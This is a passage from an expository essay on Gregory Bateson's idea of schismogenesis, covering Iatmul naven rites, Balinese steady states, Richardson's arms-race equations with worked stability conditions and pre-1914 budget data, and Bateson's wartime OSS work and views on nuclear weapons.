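1. Two clans become more competitive, and their members boast at and insult one another more often.
2. An uncle and nephew usually belong to different clans, so some of these exchanges take place between an uncle and his nephew.
3. The uncles respond with naven.
4. The ceremony and the gifts that follow strengthen the tie between uncle and nephew, and so between their clans.
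5. The clans become less likely to break apart.

The tie between uncle and nephew was important because little else held a village together. There were no chiefs or courts, and the large villages were always on the point of splitting. When one did split, it always split between male-descent groups, with a clan or a larger group of clans leaving together. Marriages created links across these groups, but the Iatmul married almost at random, so the next generation was unlikely to renew any particular link. A man could keep an old link alive by treating a distant relative as his nephew, giving him a name and celebrating his achievements. The nephew would then help when his uncle was building a house. Bateson argued that the villages could not have grown so big without naven or something like it. He also collected three myths in which an uncle murders his nephew, and each time the community then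 more or less falls apart and its people scatter.

Bateson also looked for the opposite link, in which too much inequality sets off rivalry. In the village of Tambunum, if two little boys did something that looked homosexual to their playmates, the playmates gave them sticks and made them fight. The Iatmul saw such behavior as putting one of the boys in a woman's role. Bateson thought people who grew up with such switches learned to expect and produce them, so each person carried some of the society's power to correct itself.

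### What the evidence can bear

Bateson admitted that he could not easily demonstrate the effect on society. That would require showing that greater rivalry between clans made nephews act more often as their uncles' rivals, and that the extra navens made the society more stable. He thought this would be extremely difficult to measure. His 1936 chapter on the naven ceremony's social function had no statistics either, and he called its conclusions unproven.

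The link between boasting and naven is weaker than it first appears. Bateson saw only five navens in which anyone carried out any of the ritual. They celebrated children who had worked sago for the first time, two canoes, a feast at which a young man had killed a pig, and a nephew's dance in the mask of one of his uncle's ancestors. None was a reply to boasting. He never saw an uncle complete the gesture for that reason, though people told him it could happen. When he asked the Iatmul what naven was for, they listed achievements first and mentioned boasting as an afterthought. He may have been right that boasting was more significant, but he was trusting his own theory over the account of the people who performed the ceremony.

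Full-scale navens were also expensive, which limited how often they took place. Usually the uncle only called out a ritual greeting and threw some lime over his nephew. A restraint this expensive may not be able to increase as fast as the rivalry it has to control.

In 1936 Bateson listed the boasting nephew and the self-shaming uncle as a "curious and possibly factitious" case of complementary schismogenesis, but in 1958 he used the same exchange as an example of a cure. The test is whether the nephew boasts more or less afterwards. The remark that the threat usually silenced him favours the later reading, but it does not show whether he boasted less in the following week.

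A better test would need several years of records from several villages, with counts of clan brawls, boasts in front of uncles and navens. If Bateson was right, navens should become more frequent after a period of conflict between two clans, and those clans should then quarrel less than similar clans without a recent naven. The test would also have to control for wealth, since a village with plenty of pigs might hold more ceremonies and have less to fight about.

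### Shame, tears and contradictory roles

The anthropologist Eric Silverman lived in Tambunum between 1988 and 1990 and published a book about naven in 2001. Leavitt (2009) reports that villagers performed the rite on Silverman when he speared his first fish and again when he learned to paddle a canoe standing up. Silverman found that the uncle's gesture left both men in tears of shame, while the audience pitied them. In a passage that Losche (2009) quotes, he writes that the ceremonies seemed to bring no closure of any kind, "just the opposite". He interprets naven as expressing men's mixed feelings about their mothers and their own manhood, and calls it "a mockery of mothering and manhood" on the website of the Institute for Intercultural Studies.

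This is evidence against any claim that naven leaves people feeling calmer. It is weaker evidence against Bateson's 1958 argument, which depends on what happens between the clans afterwards. Shame may be part of the mechanism, since a shamed nephew hurries to hand over his shells. Silverman was also working half a century after Bateson, long after head-hunting had ended, and Bateson had already suspected that the ceremony's social function varied between villages.

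Leavitt doubts that Silverman has shown what the participants feel, because the book includes none of their own accounts. Someone may weep at a moving performance without being ashamed of his manhood. Losche finds Silverman's psychoanalytic principles too general. If men everywhere love and resent their mothers, those feelings cannot explain why the Iatmul in particular developed naven.

Houseman and Severi (1998) argue in *Naven or the Other Self* that a ritual builds a network of relationships in which contradictory ways of relating to someone come together. In Bateson's own analysis, for example, the uncle acts as both mother and wife to his nephew. In *Relations rituelles et recontextualisation*, Houseman calls his approach Batesonian and argues that studies of a rite's possible consequences and studies of the ideas behind it both miss how the ritual action is organised. This may well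 be a better description of naven, but it leaves open whether reducing rivalry is one of the ceremony's consequences.

### Bali

Bateson went to Bali soon after finishing *Naven*. He had looked among the Iatmul for something that restrained schismogenesis once it was under way, but according to his 1949 essay, it seldom started in Bali.

The Balinese way of handling quarrels is the clearest example. Two men who had fallen out would register their quarrel with the Rajah's local representative and agree that whoever spoke to the other first would pay a fine or make an offering to the gods. They could cancel the agreement if they later made up. Small children had a simpler version of this custom. Bateson thought the effect was to fix the relationship where it stood. Nobody was trying to make the men friends again, but while they were not speaking, they could not trade worse and worse insults.

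In Bali, rank gave people little to compete for. A man could lose his place in the village council by breaking the rules, but he could not overtake anyone, and if the council took him back he returned to the same place. Bateson noticed a similar lack of build-up in the arts. Music did not rise to a climax as modern Western music does, and a storyteller would stop after a sentence or two and wait for somebody to ask a question.

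Bateson traced this to early childhood. A mother would tease her baby until it grew excited and flung its arms around her neck, and then her attention would wander. The child would work itself up into a tantrum, which she watched with amusement or brushed aside. After many such disappointments, he argued, children learned to distrust any exchange that builds towards a climax. He took the babies' excitement as a sign that the tendency to escalate is widespread among humans and that upbringing can suppress it. But he conceded that his material was not precise enough to show how the learning took place.

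Bateson thought that both upbringing and occasional intervention by the village kept Bali steady. The village's fines were usually small at first, but they rose steeply if the offender delayed. If he seemed to be defying the village, it raised the fine to an enormous sum and took away his membership until he gave way, after which it might excuse part of the fine. This is also escalation, but it soon ends because the village is so much stronger than the offender. The Iatmul had no body that could intervene in this way.

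Bateson compared Balinese life to a tightrope walker, who has to keep moving the balancing pole to stay up. The Balinese were always busy with ceremonies, dances and offerings, but they were not trying to maximize any one thing, such as money or prestige. He thought this was why so much activity did not lead to runaway escalation.

The evidence on war is mixed. In the late 1930s, people told Bateson that the old wars between the Rajahs had involved a good deal of mutual avoidance. The villagers of Bajoeng Gede explained their old rampart and ditch by saying that if two men quarrelled, one would dig a ditch around his house, and the other would come to fight, find the ditch and go home. Those wars had ended before his visit, and people may have remembered them as gentler than they were. Bateson himself mentioned an exception, the Balinese kingdom of Karangasem, which set out to conquer the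 neighbouring island of Lombok early in the eighteenth century. He supposed that the people of Karangasem must have developed a very different attitude to war, which nobody had studied. If mothers there teased their babies as the mothers he observed did, that upbringing was not enough to prevent a war of conquest.

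## Richardson's equations and Bateson's use of them

Bateson opened his essay on Bali's steady state with some mathematics. In 1936 he had guessed that schismogenesis should follow a simple law of growth, but he had no equation for it. In 1939 Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and weather forecaster, published a pair of equations for arms races, and Bateson tried to restate his own theory in the same form. He thought this sharpened the distinction between symmetrical and complementary schismogenesis. The equations also help determine whether a rivalry of the sort he described would keep growing, which his prose leaves open.

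### A forecaster of weather and war

Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker and pacifist, drove an ambulance during the First World War for a Quaker volunteer unit that served with a French infantry division. While the unit rested, he worked on calculating the weather and on a paper about "the mathematical psychology of war". According to *Cloudy with a Chance of War* in Nautilus, a friend from the unit remembered him saying "let x be the will to hate". He left the Meteorological Office in 1920, when it became part of the Air Ministry, and took a degree in psychology at 48.

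The game theorist Anatol Rapoport explains in the encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry* that weather looks like chance to anyone who does not know how masses of air move, but it follows physical laws, and Richardson suspected that war was similar. His trial weather forecast for central Europe showed how badly such a calculation can go wrong. It calculated that the air pressure rose by 145 millibars in six hours, when it had hardly changed. Richardson had sound physical laws for the weather, but he had to guess the laws of war.

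Richardson set out the full theory in a 91-page monograph, *Generalized foreign politics: a study in group psychology* (1939). It left out ultimatums, alliances, territorial claims and the calculations of statesmen. He later wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Bateson had wanted social psychology to follow individuals as they reacted to each other, but Richardson represented everyone on each side by a single number.

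### Threat, cost and grievance

The two numbers are x and y, the arms of two rival nations, which he usually measured by yearly spending. The equations are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the speed at which x is changing. Three things on the right affect it.

- **Threat (ky).** The more arms the other side has, the faster this side adds its own. Richardson called k a "defence coefficient". If k is 0.3 and the rival spends 100 units, the threat pushes this side's spending up by 30 units a year.
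- **Fatigue (−ax).** Arms are expensive and people tire of paying for them, so the more a nation already has, the harder this term pulls its spending down.
- **Grievance (g).** This is a constant that does not depend on arms at all. It is positive when a nation is dissatisfied, for instance with a treaty, and negative when it is content.

The letters l, b and h do the same jobs for the second nation. All four coefficients k, l, a and b are positive.

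*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, applies the equations to disarmament. If both sides have no arms and no grievances, neither begins to arm. If they scrap their arms but keep their grievances, spending starts again at once, at the rates g and h. If only one side disarms, the other's arms remain a threat, and the disarmed side begins to rearm. The notes quote Richardson's phrase for the lasting kind of peace, "permanent peace by disarmament and satisfaction".

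### When a race settles

Suppose for a moment that the second nation's arms stay fixed. The first nation stops adding arms when fatigue balances threat and grievance, so that ax = ky + g. Its resting level is therefore (ky + g)/a, and each extra unit on the other side raises that level by k/a. In the same way, each extra unit on the first side raises the second nation's resting level by l/b. After one trip round the loop, then, an extra unit of arms comes back to the side that added it as

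(k/a) × (l/b) = kl/ab

The race settles if ab is greater than kl, because each trip around the loop then adds less than the one before. If kl is greater than ab, each trip adds more and the race runs away.

Solving the equations gives the same condition. Neither side changes its arms when x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). Any departure from that point is a mixture of two parts, each of which changes over time as e^(λt), where λ is one of the two solutions of

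λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

Both solutions are real numbers. Their sum is −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both solutions are negative, so every disturbance dies away. If kl is greater, one solution is positive, and its part of the disturbance grows exponentially until it is much larger than the other part.

For two identical nations that start with equal arms, x and y stay equal and the equations reduce to dx/dt = (k − a)x + g. If k = 0.3, a = 0.2 and g = 0, then dx/dt = 0.1x, and both sides double their arms about every seven years (ln 2 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 6.9). If k = 0.2, a = 0.3 and g = 5, then dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x, which is zero when x is 50. Nations that start at 10 reach about 30 after seven years and 40 after fourteen, while nations that start at 80 fall to about 65 and then 57.5. Both pairs eventually settle at 50.

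Because the condition depends on the products ab and kl, a calm nation can offset an excitable one. A nation with k = 0.4 and a = 0.2 would enter a runaway arms race with an identical rival. If its rival instead has l = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the race settles, since ab is 0.06 and kl is only 0.04.

The condition does not include grievances. In the stable case above, doubling g to 10 moves the resting level from 50 to 100 but does not cause a runaway. Two contented nations can also have a runaway. If k = 0.3, a = 0.2 and g = −5, then dx/dt = 0.1x − 5, and x = 50 is a tipping point. Nations that start at 51 reach about 70 after thirty years, while nations that start at 49 fall to about 30. An outsider who saw the pair that started at 51 arming would probably conclude that they had hostile aims. Richardson thought that such mistakes were common and that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions"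 was defensiveness.

Rapoport also mentions Richardson's result that three nations can be unstable together even if any two of them would be stable. For example, if three identical nations each react to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.12, and fatigue is 0.2, any two of them alone would reach a steady level of arms. With all three present, the combined reaction coefficient is 0.24, and their arms grow by about 4 per cent a year.

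### The budgets of 1909–1913

Richardson tested the theory on European military spending before the First World War. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (1938), he redefined x as "threats minus co-operation", because trade, travel and correspondence went on between the two camps while they threatened each other. The new definition also made sense of the negative values that the equations can produce, which are impossible for a quantity of weapons. A negative x now meant that co-operation outweighed threat.

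He then made some simplifying assumptions. The two alliances, France with Russia and Germany with Austria-Hungary, were about the same size, so he gave them the same coefficients (k = l and a = b). He also treated co-operation, for which he used trade as the measure, as constant. If U and V are the two alliances' budgets, adding the equations together gives

d(U + V)/dt = (k − a)(U + V − S)

where S is a fixed amount that depends on trade and grievances. In words, the yearly rise in total spending should be proportional to the amount by which the total exceeds S. If Richardson plotted the rise against the total, the points should fall on a straight line.

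The budgets below are in millions of pounds. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* lists them by country, and the alliance totals and the gap are calculated from those figures.

| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | 31.4 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 34.0 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 40.7 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 51.3 |
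| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 44.4 |

Richardson plotted the four yearly rises in the five years of budgets, each against the average of the totals before and after it. The total rose by £5.6 million around an average of £202 million, by £10.1 million around £210 million, by £23.8 million around £227 million and by £50.3 million around £264 million. These four points lie very close to a line with a slope of 0.73 a year, on which the rise would be zero at a total of about £195 million.

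The excess over £195 million grew roughly exponentially, from about £4 million to 10, 20, 44 and 94 million, a little more than doubling each year. The total grew at an increasing rate, by about 3, 5, 11 and 21 per cent in successive years. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reprints Richardson's reaction to the fit. He was "incredulous" and looked in vain for a simple mistake. He concluded that foreign politics in those years had been rather like a machine, somewhere between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man".

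Richardson read the point where the line crosses zero, which he put at £194 million, as the amount of military spending that the goodwill between the alliances could have offset. They spent £199 million in 1909, and so the race began. Rapoport points out that this implies slightly smaller budgets, or a little more trade between the blocs, might have tipped Europe towards unity. That is a large conclusion to draw from a difference of about 2 per cent, especially as the tipping point lies below every total in the data and comes from extending the line.

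### What the straight line leaves out

Rapoport found the fit "less than impressive" because Richardson had many adjustable parameters and very few points. The simplified line has only two parameters, its slope and its intercept, so four points that lie close to it are some evidence for a linear relationship, but much weaker evidence that the alliances were reacting to each other.

If neither alliance had reacted to the other, and each had raised its budget every year by 73 per cent of its spending above some base level, their combined budgets would still have given the same straight line. The slope gives only the difference between k and a, so the data cannot distinguish a strong reaction to the enemy from spending that drives its own growth. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, calls this an identification problem. Exponential growth can come from a military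 industry that lobbies for more orders at home, or from two countries that are both arming against a third. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith cites, took the stronger view that the histories of particular weapons make the idea of action and reaction "at least highly dubious".

Richardson's assumptions have a further consequence that his own budgets can test. Subtracting one equation from the other, instead of adding them, gives

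d(U − V)/dt = −(k + a)(U − V) + a constant

The gap between the alliances should therefore approach a fixed value more and more slowly. In fact it widened by 2.6, then 6.7, then 10.6, and then narrowed by 6.9. Much of the mismatch comes from Germany, whose budget hardly changed between 1909 and 1911 and then jumped from 68.2 to 95.4 between 1912 and 1913. Giving each alliance its own coefficients might make the equations fit the figures better, but Rapoport's objection about adjustable numbers would then apply fully.

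Better evidence of a reaction would come from what governments said and did about their rivals. Smith gives the example of Britain's explicit policy before 1914 of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Britain was not among the four countries in Richardson's data.

Smith also points out that, unlike Richardson's equations for the atmosphere, these are vague about what their terms represent. The variables could stand for budgets, warships, warheads or hostility, and the coefficient a could measure fatigue, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country moves towards the forces it wants. Researchers can therefore keep changing the measure or the time lag until the results fit what they already believed, and a test may fail because of the measure rather than the equations. Richardson noted that some wars began without an arms race.

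Later researchers have applied the equations to many other rivalries, including that of the United States and the Soviet Union. The results have been disappointing, according to Nikolaidou and Smith, and Smith concludes that there is limited evidence of stable Richardson equations. India and Pakistan looked like a better case, with some evidence of action and reaction in their military spending from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both countries went nuclear. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, applied the model to the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. They found that the data did not bear out one of the model's important predictions, and concluded that it was of limited use for describing how conflicts escalate.

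The stability condition follows from the equations and does not depend on any of these tests. An investigator who uses it needs to find out how strongly each side reacts to the other and how strongly cost holds each side back. The investigator also has to judge, case by case, whether a real pair of nations behaves enough like the equations for the condition to apply.

### Bateson's two stimulus terms

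Bateson wanted to state the difference between his two kinds of schismogenesis formally rather than to predict military budgets. In his 1949 essay, he expressed it as a difference in what each party responds to.

Bateson used Richardson's equations for rivalry to describe symmetrical schismogenesis. In the pair of equations above, a nation responds to its rival's total arms, but in a rivalry it responds to the amount by which the rival is ahead. If A and B are the levels of the two parties' actions, the stimulus to the first party is (B − A), and it tries to catch up when this is positive. Bateson suggested that boasting might follow similar equations, although it is much harder to measure than spending on arms.

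For complementary schismogenesis, Bateson reversed the sign, so that the stimulus to A is (A − B). The party that is ahead therefore pushes further ahead while the other gives way. Richardson had published equations that included submission, but Bateson did not think they fitted, because in them submissiveness slowed a nation's arming and eventually reversed it. He wanted to describe a relationship in which one party's dominance and the other's submission grow together. He also liked that his version makes one party's actions negative, so that submission is treated as negative dominance and watching as negative showing off.

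Bateson did not work out what these terms do when nothing else is present, but the algebra is short. Let each party respond to the symmetrical stimulus at a rate r:

dA/dt = r(B − A)

dB/dt = r(A − B)

Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the gap, B − A, shrinks towards zero at a rate of 2r times its size. Adding the equations shows that the total, A + B, never changes. If A starts at 40 and B at 60, both move towards 50 and stop. If the leader refuses to come down, A climbs only to 60. Either way, the two sides end up equal and the rivalry does not escalate.

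Richardson came to a similar conclusion. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces his rivalry equations, which also include fatigue and grievance:

dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g

dy/dt = L(x − y) − by + h

The rivalry equations are the original equations with K and L as the threat coefficients and the fatigue coefficients increased to a + K and b + L. The race settles if (a + K)(b + L) is greater than KL, which is always true. Since arms races do happen, Richardson judged that rivalry alone was "not an adequate description" of how nations interact, although he had no doubt that it had some effect. He regarded his original pair as a model of fear, in which a nation gets no comfort from being ahead. If it has 100 units and the other has 50, those 50 still push it to arm, whereas in a pure rivalry it would relax.

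The complementary stimulus behaves quite differently:

dA/dt = r(A − B)

dB/dt = r(B − A)

The gap now grows exponentially, at a rate of 2r times its size, while the total again stays the same. If r = 0.1, A starts at 51 and B starts at 49, the gap of 2 grows to about 15 after ten years and 109 after twenty, when A is at about 105 and B at −5. Two exactly equal parties would stay equal, but even the slightest difference grows until one is the master and the other the servant.

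Bateson's two terms produce a runaway in complementary schismogenesis but not in symmetrical schismogenesis, the kind arms races are supposed to illustrate. The terms do fit his observation that a little rivalry eases an unequal relationship, as in the squire's cricket match. If a relationship contains both rivalry, with strength r, and dominance, with strength c, the stimulus to A is r(B − A) + c(A − B), which equals (r − c)(B − A). The two tendencies partly cancel, and whether the gap closes or widens depends on which is stronger. Bateson was tempted to think that the two were psychologically incompatible for some such reason.

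### What a symmetrical runaway needs

If responding to (B − A) alone leads to a draw, something else must keep both sides' arms growing. The simplest possibility is that each side wants to be ahead by a fixed amount, m. The stimulus to A becomes (B + m − A), and the stimulus to B becomes (A + m − B). When the two are level, each adds rm a year. With r = 0.5 and m = 10, both grow by 5 units a year for ever, and neither gets its lead. Because this growth is linear, its percentage rate falls, from 5 per cent a year when each side has 100 units to 2.5 per cent when each has 200. In the equations, a wish for a fixed lead works like one of Richardson's grievances, with g = rm, so fatigue can stop the growth. If cost reduces each side's arms by 5 per cent a year, both level off at 100 units.

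Exponential growth needs an ingredient that grows with the arms themselves, and a mistake about the other side's strength can supply it. Suppose each side wants only to be equal but believes that the other has 10 per cent more than it really has, perhaps because the other keeps its programme secret. If both respond at a rate of 0.5, then

dA/dt = 0.5(1.1B − A)

and the same holds for B with the letters exchanged. When the sides are level this becomes 0.05A, so both grow by 5 per cent a year and double about every fourteen years. Multiplying out the bracket gives 0.55B − 0.5A, which is Richardson's original equation with k = 0.55 and a = 0.5, just on the runaway side of his condition.

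The race still runs away if only A overestimates and B counts accurately. In that case kl is 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, which is greater than ab at 0.25. Arms grow at about 2.4 per cent a year, and A ends up about 5 per cent ahead of B. B's arms grow exponentially even though B wants only parity and has made no mistake.

A side that counts perfectly but wants to be 10 per cent ahead produces the same equation as a side that wants parity but overestimates its rival's arms by 10 per cent. Nobody can tell the two apart from a chart of spending, but they need different remedies. Better information or inspections might correct the overestimate, but would not remove a wish for superiority. Bateson's point that people respond to what they think an act means applies to the equations here, because a side's estimate of its rival's arms is part of what it responds to.

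People may also respond to the latest increase in the other side's aggressiveness rather than to its level, as when each person answers the other's last boast. Beckmann and colleagues worked out a version of the model that assumes this. If both sides answer a rise with a smaller rise, the conflict always returns to its normal level, and how quickly each side calms down affects only the time this takes. They found this more plausible than the original model, in which the outcome depends on the balance between reaction and cooling off.

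### Climax and release

Bateson expected a climax and a release even where Richardson's equations allow a runaway. He was led to this idea by a paper on children's play, in which the psychoanalyst Erik Homburger (later Erikson) linked parts of the body to modes of behaviour such as intruding, taking in and holding back. Bateson noticed that these modes were all themes for complementary relationships. This made him think of orgasm as the model for how an interaction ends, with release coming when bodily or nervous involvement reaches a certain intensity. He offered no measurements to support this.

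Richardson's equations cannot produce a curve that rises and then falls for two identical rivals. When x and y are equal, the rate at which arms change depends only on how many arms there are. If arms were rising when they stood at 70, they will rise whenever they stand at 70, so they can never come back down through that level. For arms to fall again, a second quantity would have to change too, such as tension that builds up during the contest and then discharges. Bateson did not write an equation for such a quantity.

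His idea of a climax and release is easier to apply to a brawl than to military spending. The spending totals for 1909 to 1913 rose faster every year and showed no sign of a peak. The figures are consistent with the idea if the climax is the war itself, but then the idea does not indicate when the release will come. Beckmann and colleagues similarly suggest interpreting a runaway by supposing a threshold beyond which a conflict changes its nature and open fighting begins. The equations do not contain that threshold either, and Smith notes that exponential growth in spending could in principle end in bankruptcy.

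Bateson thought that the hope of a climactic release was often a powerful motive in war. He wrote that very few of the people who take part in a modern war ever experience one, although the "insidious myth" of total war persists. The officials and legislators who vote for a bigger arms budget are not in the state of bodily excitement that Bateson had in mind, and he did not explain how the feeling would spread to them from the fighters.

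In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), Richardson counted only three great arms races. Two had ended in war, in 1914 and 1939, and the third was still going on. Three cases were too few for statistics, so he returned to motives and to his 1939 equations, which included submissiveness and which he called a caricature. Arms are meant to overawe an enemy, but they also provoke him to defend himself. A race might end without fighting if the nation that had fallen behind became more overawed than provoked and stopped trying to catch up.

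## How Bateson applied the idea to war and nuclear weapons

Bateson applied schismogenesis to international politics in the 1935 article that introduced the term, before he had any equations for it. He described the nations of Europe as far advanced in the symmetrical form and "ready to fly at each other's throats". He saw the growing hostility between social classes within each nation as a symptom of the complementary form. He also thought that the new dictatorships were in the early stages of complementary schismogenesis, because a dictator's associates pushed him into ever greater pride and assertiveness.

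Bateson wrote only one sentence about the dictators, but the loop might work like this. The associates defer to the dictator, and when nobody objects to a bold claim, he makes a bolder one. Anyone who objects now stands out more than before, so the associates defer further. A dictator can be in a symmetrical race with other governments at the same time, and years of flattery at home may make it harder for him to back down abroad.

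Bateson gave no evidence for these remarks, citing no budgets, speeches or treaties. War came four years later, but many people had expected it without his theory. His more distinctive claim was that governments were reacting to each other's reactions. To test it, a historian would need to know what ministers were responding to when they asked for more weapons, a question Bateson left open in *Naven*.

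### The Office of Strategic Services

According to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Gregory Bateson Papers MS.098*, Bateson was a volunteer in England in the autumn of 1939, analysing Nazi radio broadcasts. He then moved to the United States and became secretary of the Committee for National Morale, which studied how to keep up public morale in wartime. From July 1943 to November 1945 he worked for the Office of Strategic Services (OSS) as a planner and specialist on Southeast Asia, and served in Ceylon, India, Burma and China.

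Bateson came closest to using schismogenesis as a weapon with a radio station that broadcast to Burma and Thailand. The station posed as Japanese and exaggerated the official Japanese line in order to undermine the real propaganda.

This was an attempt to use positive feedback, but full schismogenesis would have required the Japanese and the people they ruled to start reacting to each other. For example, the exaggerated boasts might have made listeners more sullen, which might have made the occupiers harsher, which might have made the listeners more sullen still. A radio station could start such a sequence, but only the occupiers and the occupied could keep it going, and it is unknown whether they did.

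The complementary form had a more developed use in calming a relationship down. Price (1998), in *Gregory Bateson and the OSS*, examined a position paper that Bateson wrote for the OSS in November 1944 and that the Central Intelligence Agency later released under the Freedom of Information Act. In it, Bateson discussed how American intelligence could keep working in India after the war and help maintain colonial order there.

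Bateson's advice was about who performs and who watches. He admired the Soviet government for encouraging the peoples of Siberia to revive their own dances, music and literature while the Russians acted as an appreciative audience. He argued that where white rulers make themselves the model for everyone else to watch, people eventually revive their own culture as a weapon against the rulers, as Gandhi had done with the spinning wheel. If the rulers encourage the revival themselves, people can't use it against them so easily, and the whole system is more stable.

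This applied the idea behind the squire's cricket match to an empire. The rulers still dominate, but by watching and admiring they give up part of the usual role of a superior, which eases the strain. However, a restraint on schismogenesis isn't necessarily good for everyone involved. Bateson was recommending a way to stabilize foreign rule, and many Indians would have preferred the relationship to break down.

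Price uses the paper to help explain why Bateson returned after the war to a low opinion of applied anthropology, meaning anthropology in the service of governments and other clients. Bateson had already discussed the conflict between manipulating people to build a planned society and the democratic belief in the worth of each individual in a 1942 essay on social planning, two years before he gave advice on how to manipulate a colonial population.

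On 18 August 1945, twelve days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Bateson wrote to General William Donovan, the head of the OSS, about how the atomic bomb would affect indirect methods of warfare. He thought the bomb would be useless against propaganda, subversion, guerrilla tactics and economic pressure, so nations would turn to these methods more. If he was right, a balance of bombs would shift a rivalry into other fields without ending it. An observer who counted only bombs might then think the rivalry had settled down while it was growing elsewhere.

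### The article for the atomic scientists

Bateson's "The Pattern of an Armaments Race" appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the autumn of 1946, in two parts subtitled "An Anthropological Approach" and "An Analysis of Nationalism". In a 1979 letter printed in *CoEvolution Quarterly*, he described the article as a summary of Richardson's argument "in non-mathematical form". So by 1946 he was relying on Richardson for the mechanics of arms races, as well as on his own study of the Iatmul.

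Richardson's equations allow some arms races to settle and others to escalate without limit, depending on a condition that verbal summaries tend to omit. A reader told only that arms provoke arms may therefore conclude that every arms race must end in disaster.

The atomic bomb was also hard to explain with any theory of two rivals reacting to each other, because in 1946 only the United States had one. The Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949. In Richardson's original equations, a nation feels threatened by its rival's arms even when it is ahead, so the United States would still have felt threatened by the arms the Soviet Union did have. In Bateson's account of symmetrical rivalry, a nation responds to the other's lead, so the Soviet Union should have hurried to catch up while the United States eased off. An American build-up during those years would need another explanation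 under Bateson's account, such as a wish to stay ahead or a fear of what the Soviet Union was doing in secret.

Bateson's favourite remedy was research. The Online Archive of California lists two of his other publications from 1946, an article in *Science* called "Physical Thinking and Social Problems" and a letter to *The New York Times*, whose headline described aid for the work of scientists as the best safeguard for the future. He was still asking for research thirty years later, in his first letter about the university's nuclear laboratories. He was confident that scientists could study the process but very cautious about letting them apply what they found.

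### What a rival's weakness does

Bateson made his clearest prediction about arms races in a 1971 essay on alcoholism, which he reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*. He listed armaments races among the simple examples of symmetrical relationships, alongside boxing matches and keeping up with the neighbours. He argued that schismogenesis must be weaker in a relationship that mixes the symmetrical and complementary forms. He predicted that an arms race between two nations would slow down if they accepted complementary themes such as dominance, dependency or admiration, and speed up if they rejected them.

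Bateson argued that symmetrical and complementary patterns are logical opposites. In a purely symmetrical race, nation A works harder when it estimates that B is stronger and relaxes when it estimates that B is weaker. If A sees the relationship as complementary, it does the opposite, pressing on in the hope of conquest when it notices that B is weaker.

Bateson drew a parallel with fighting wolves. If a wolf that is losing suddenly signals surrender, the winner usually stops attacking. He thought the winner had been fighting because the other wolf was fighting, so the stimulus disappeared when the other stopped. To carry on, the winner would have to switch quickly to a state of mind in which weakness invited attack. He therefore saw no need to suppose that the signal had a special power to inhibit attack.

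The stimulus terms from Bateson's 1949 essay can be combined into one formula that covers both claims about nations. If A responds to rivalry with strength r and to dominance with strength c, its total stimulus is (r − c)(B − A). Suppose A has 60 units of arms and B has 40. With r = 0.3 and c = 0.1, A's stimulus is −4 and B's is +4, so A eases off and B tries to catch up. Without the complementary element (c = 0), the figures would be −6 and +6, so a little of it slows the race. But with r = 0.1 and c = 0.3, A's stimulus is +4 and B's is −4, so A pushes ahead while B gives way.

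Complementary behavior can calm an arms race in small amounts but turn it into a conquest in large ones. Bateson's advice to accept complementary themes therefore needs qualifying, especially when the theme is dominance. Two nations may find it fairly easy to admire each other's music or depend on each other's wheat, since neither loses much by it. But accepting dominance means that one of them agrees to come second, which may be what they were quarreling about.

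Bateson had called Europe's rivalry symmetrical in an earlier article, and the events of the late 1930s are a useful test of that description. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Hitler could take part of Czechoslovakia. The following March, German troops occupied Prague. A symmetrical rival should have relaxed when its opponents gave way, but Hitler went further, as a complementary one would. Meanwhile, Britain responded to Germany's growing strength by rearming faster, as a symmetrical rival would. The two sides of an arms race may therefore follow opposite rules, which a single label for the race would hide.

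However, the prediction can't fail if the relationship is classified after the event, because it can be called symmetrical if A relaxes and complementary if A attacks. To make it a real prediction, someone would have to decide beforehand which pattern A followed, perhaps from how its leaders talked about weaker countries or how it had treated the last country to back down. A government that is thinking of cutting its weapons needs to know how its rival will respond, and if Bateson's rule is correct, the same cut could calm one rival and tempt another to attack.

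Bateson also wrote that a nation responds to its *estimate* of a rival's strength. A nation that looks weaker than it is can therefore tempt a complementary rival. A government that hides its weaknesses out of fear of conquest may alarm a symmetrical rival that only wanted to be equal, and so speed up the race between them.

### From the bottle to the bomb

At the end of his life, Bateson drew a comparison for nuclear weapons from the main subject of his 1971 essay, the alcoholic's struggle with drink. He described the alcoholic as caught in a symmetrical battle with the bottle. The man's pride is at stake, so he sets out to prove that he can resist. After he has stayed sober for a while, he seems to be winning, the challenge fades, and he is tempted to prove that he can safely take one drink. His effort relaxes once it succeeds, like that of a nation that has pulled ahead of its rival. Bateson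 thought that Alcoholics Anonymous worked by ending the battle, since its members begin by admitting that they are powerless over alcohol.

In the 1970s Bateson was a Regent of the University of California, a member of its governing board. The university had close ties with the laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos, which designed US nuclear weapons, and critics wanted the board to cut those ties. In July 1977 Bateson learned that he would join a committee examining the Livermore connection. At 3:30 one morning he wrote to the university's president, David Saxon, about the prospect of sleepless nights "with the A-bomb ticking away under my bed". CoEvolution Quarterly published the letter in 1978 as "Nuclear addiction".

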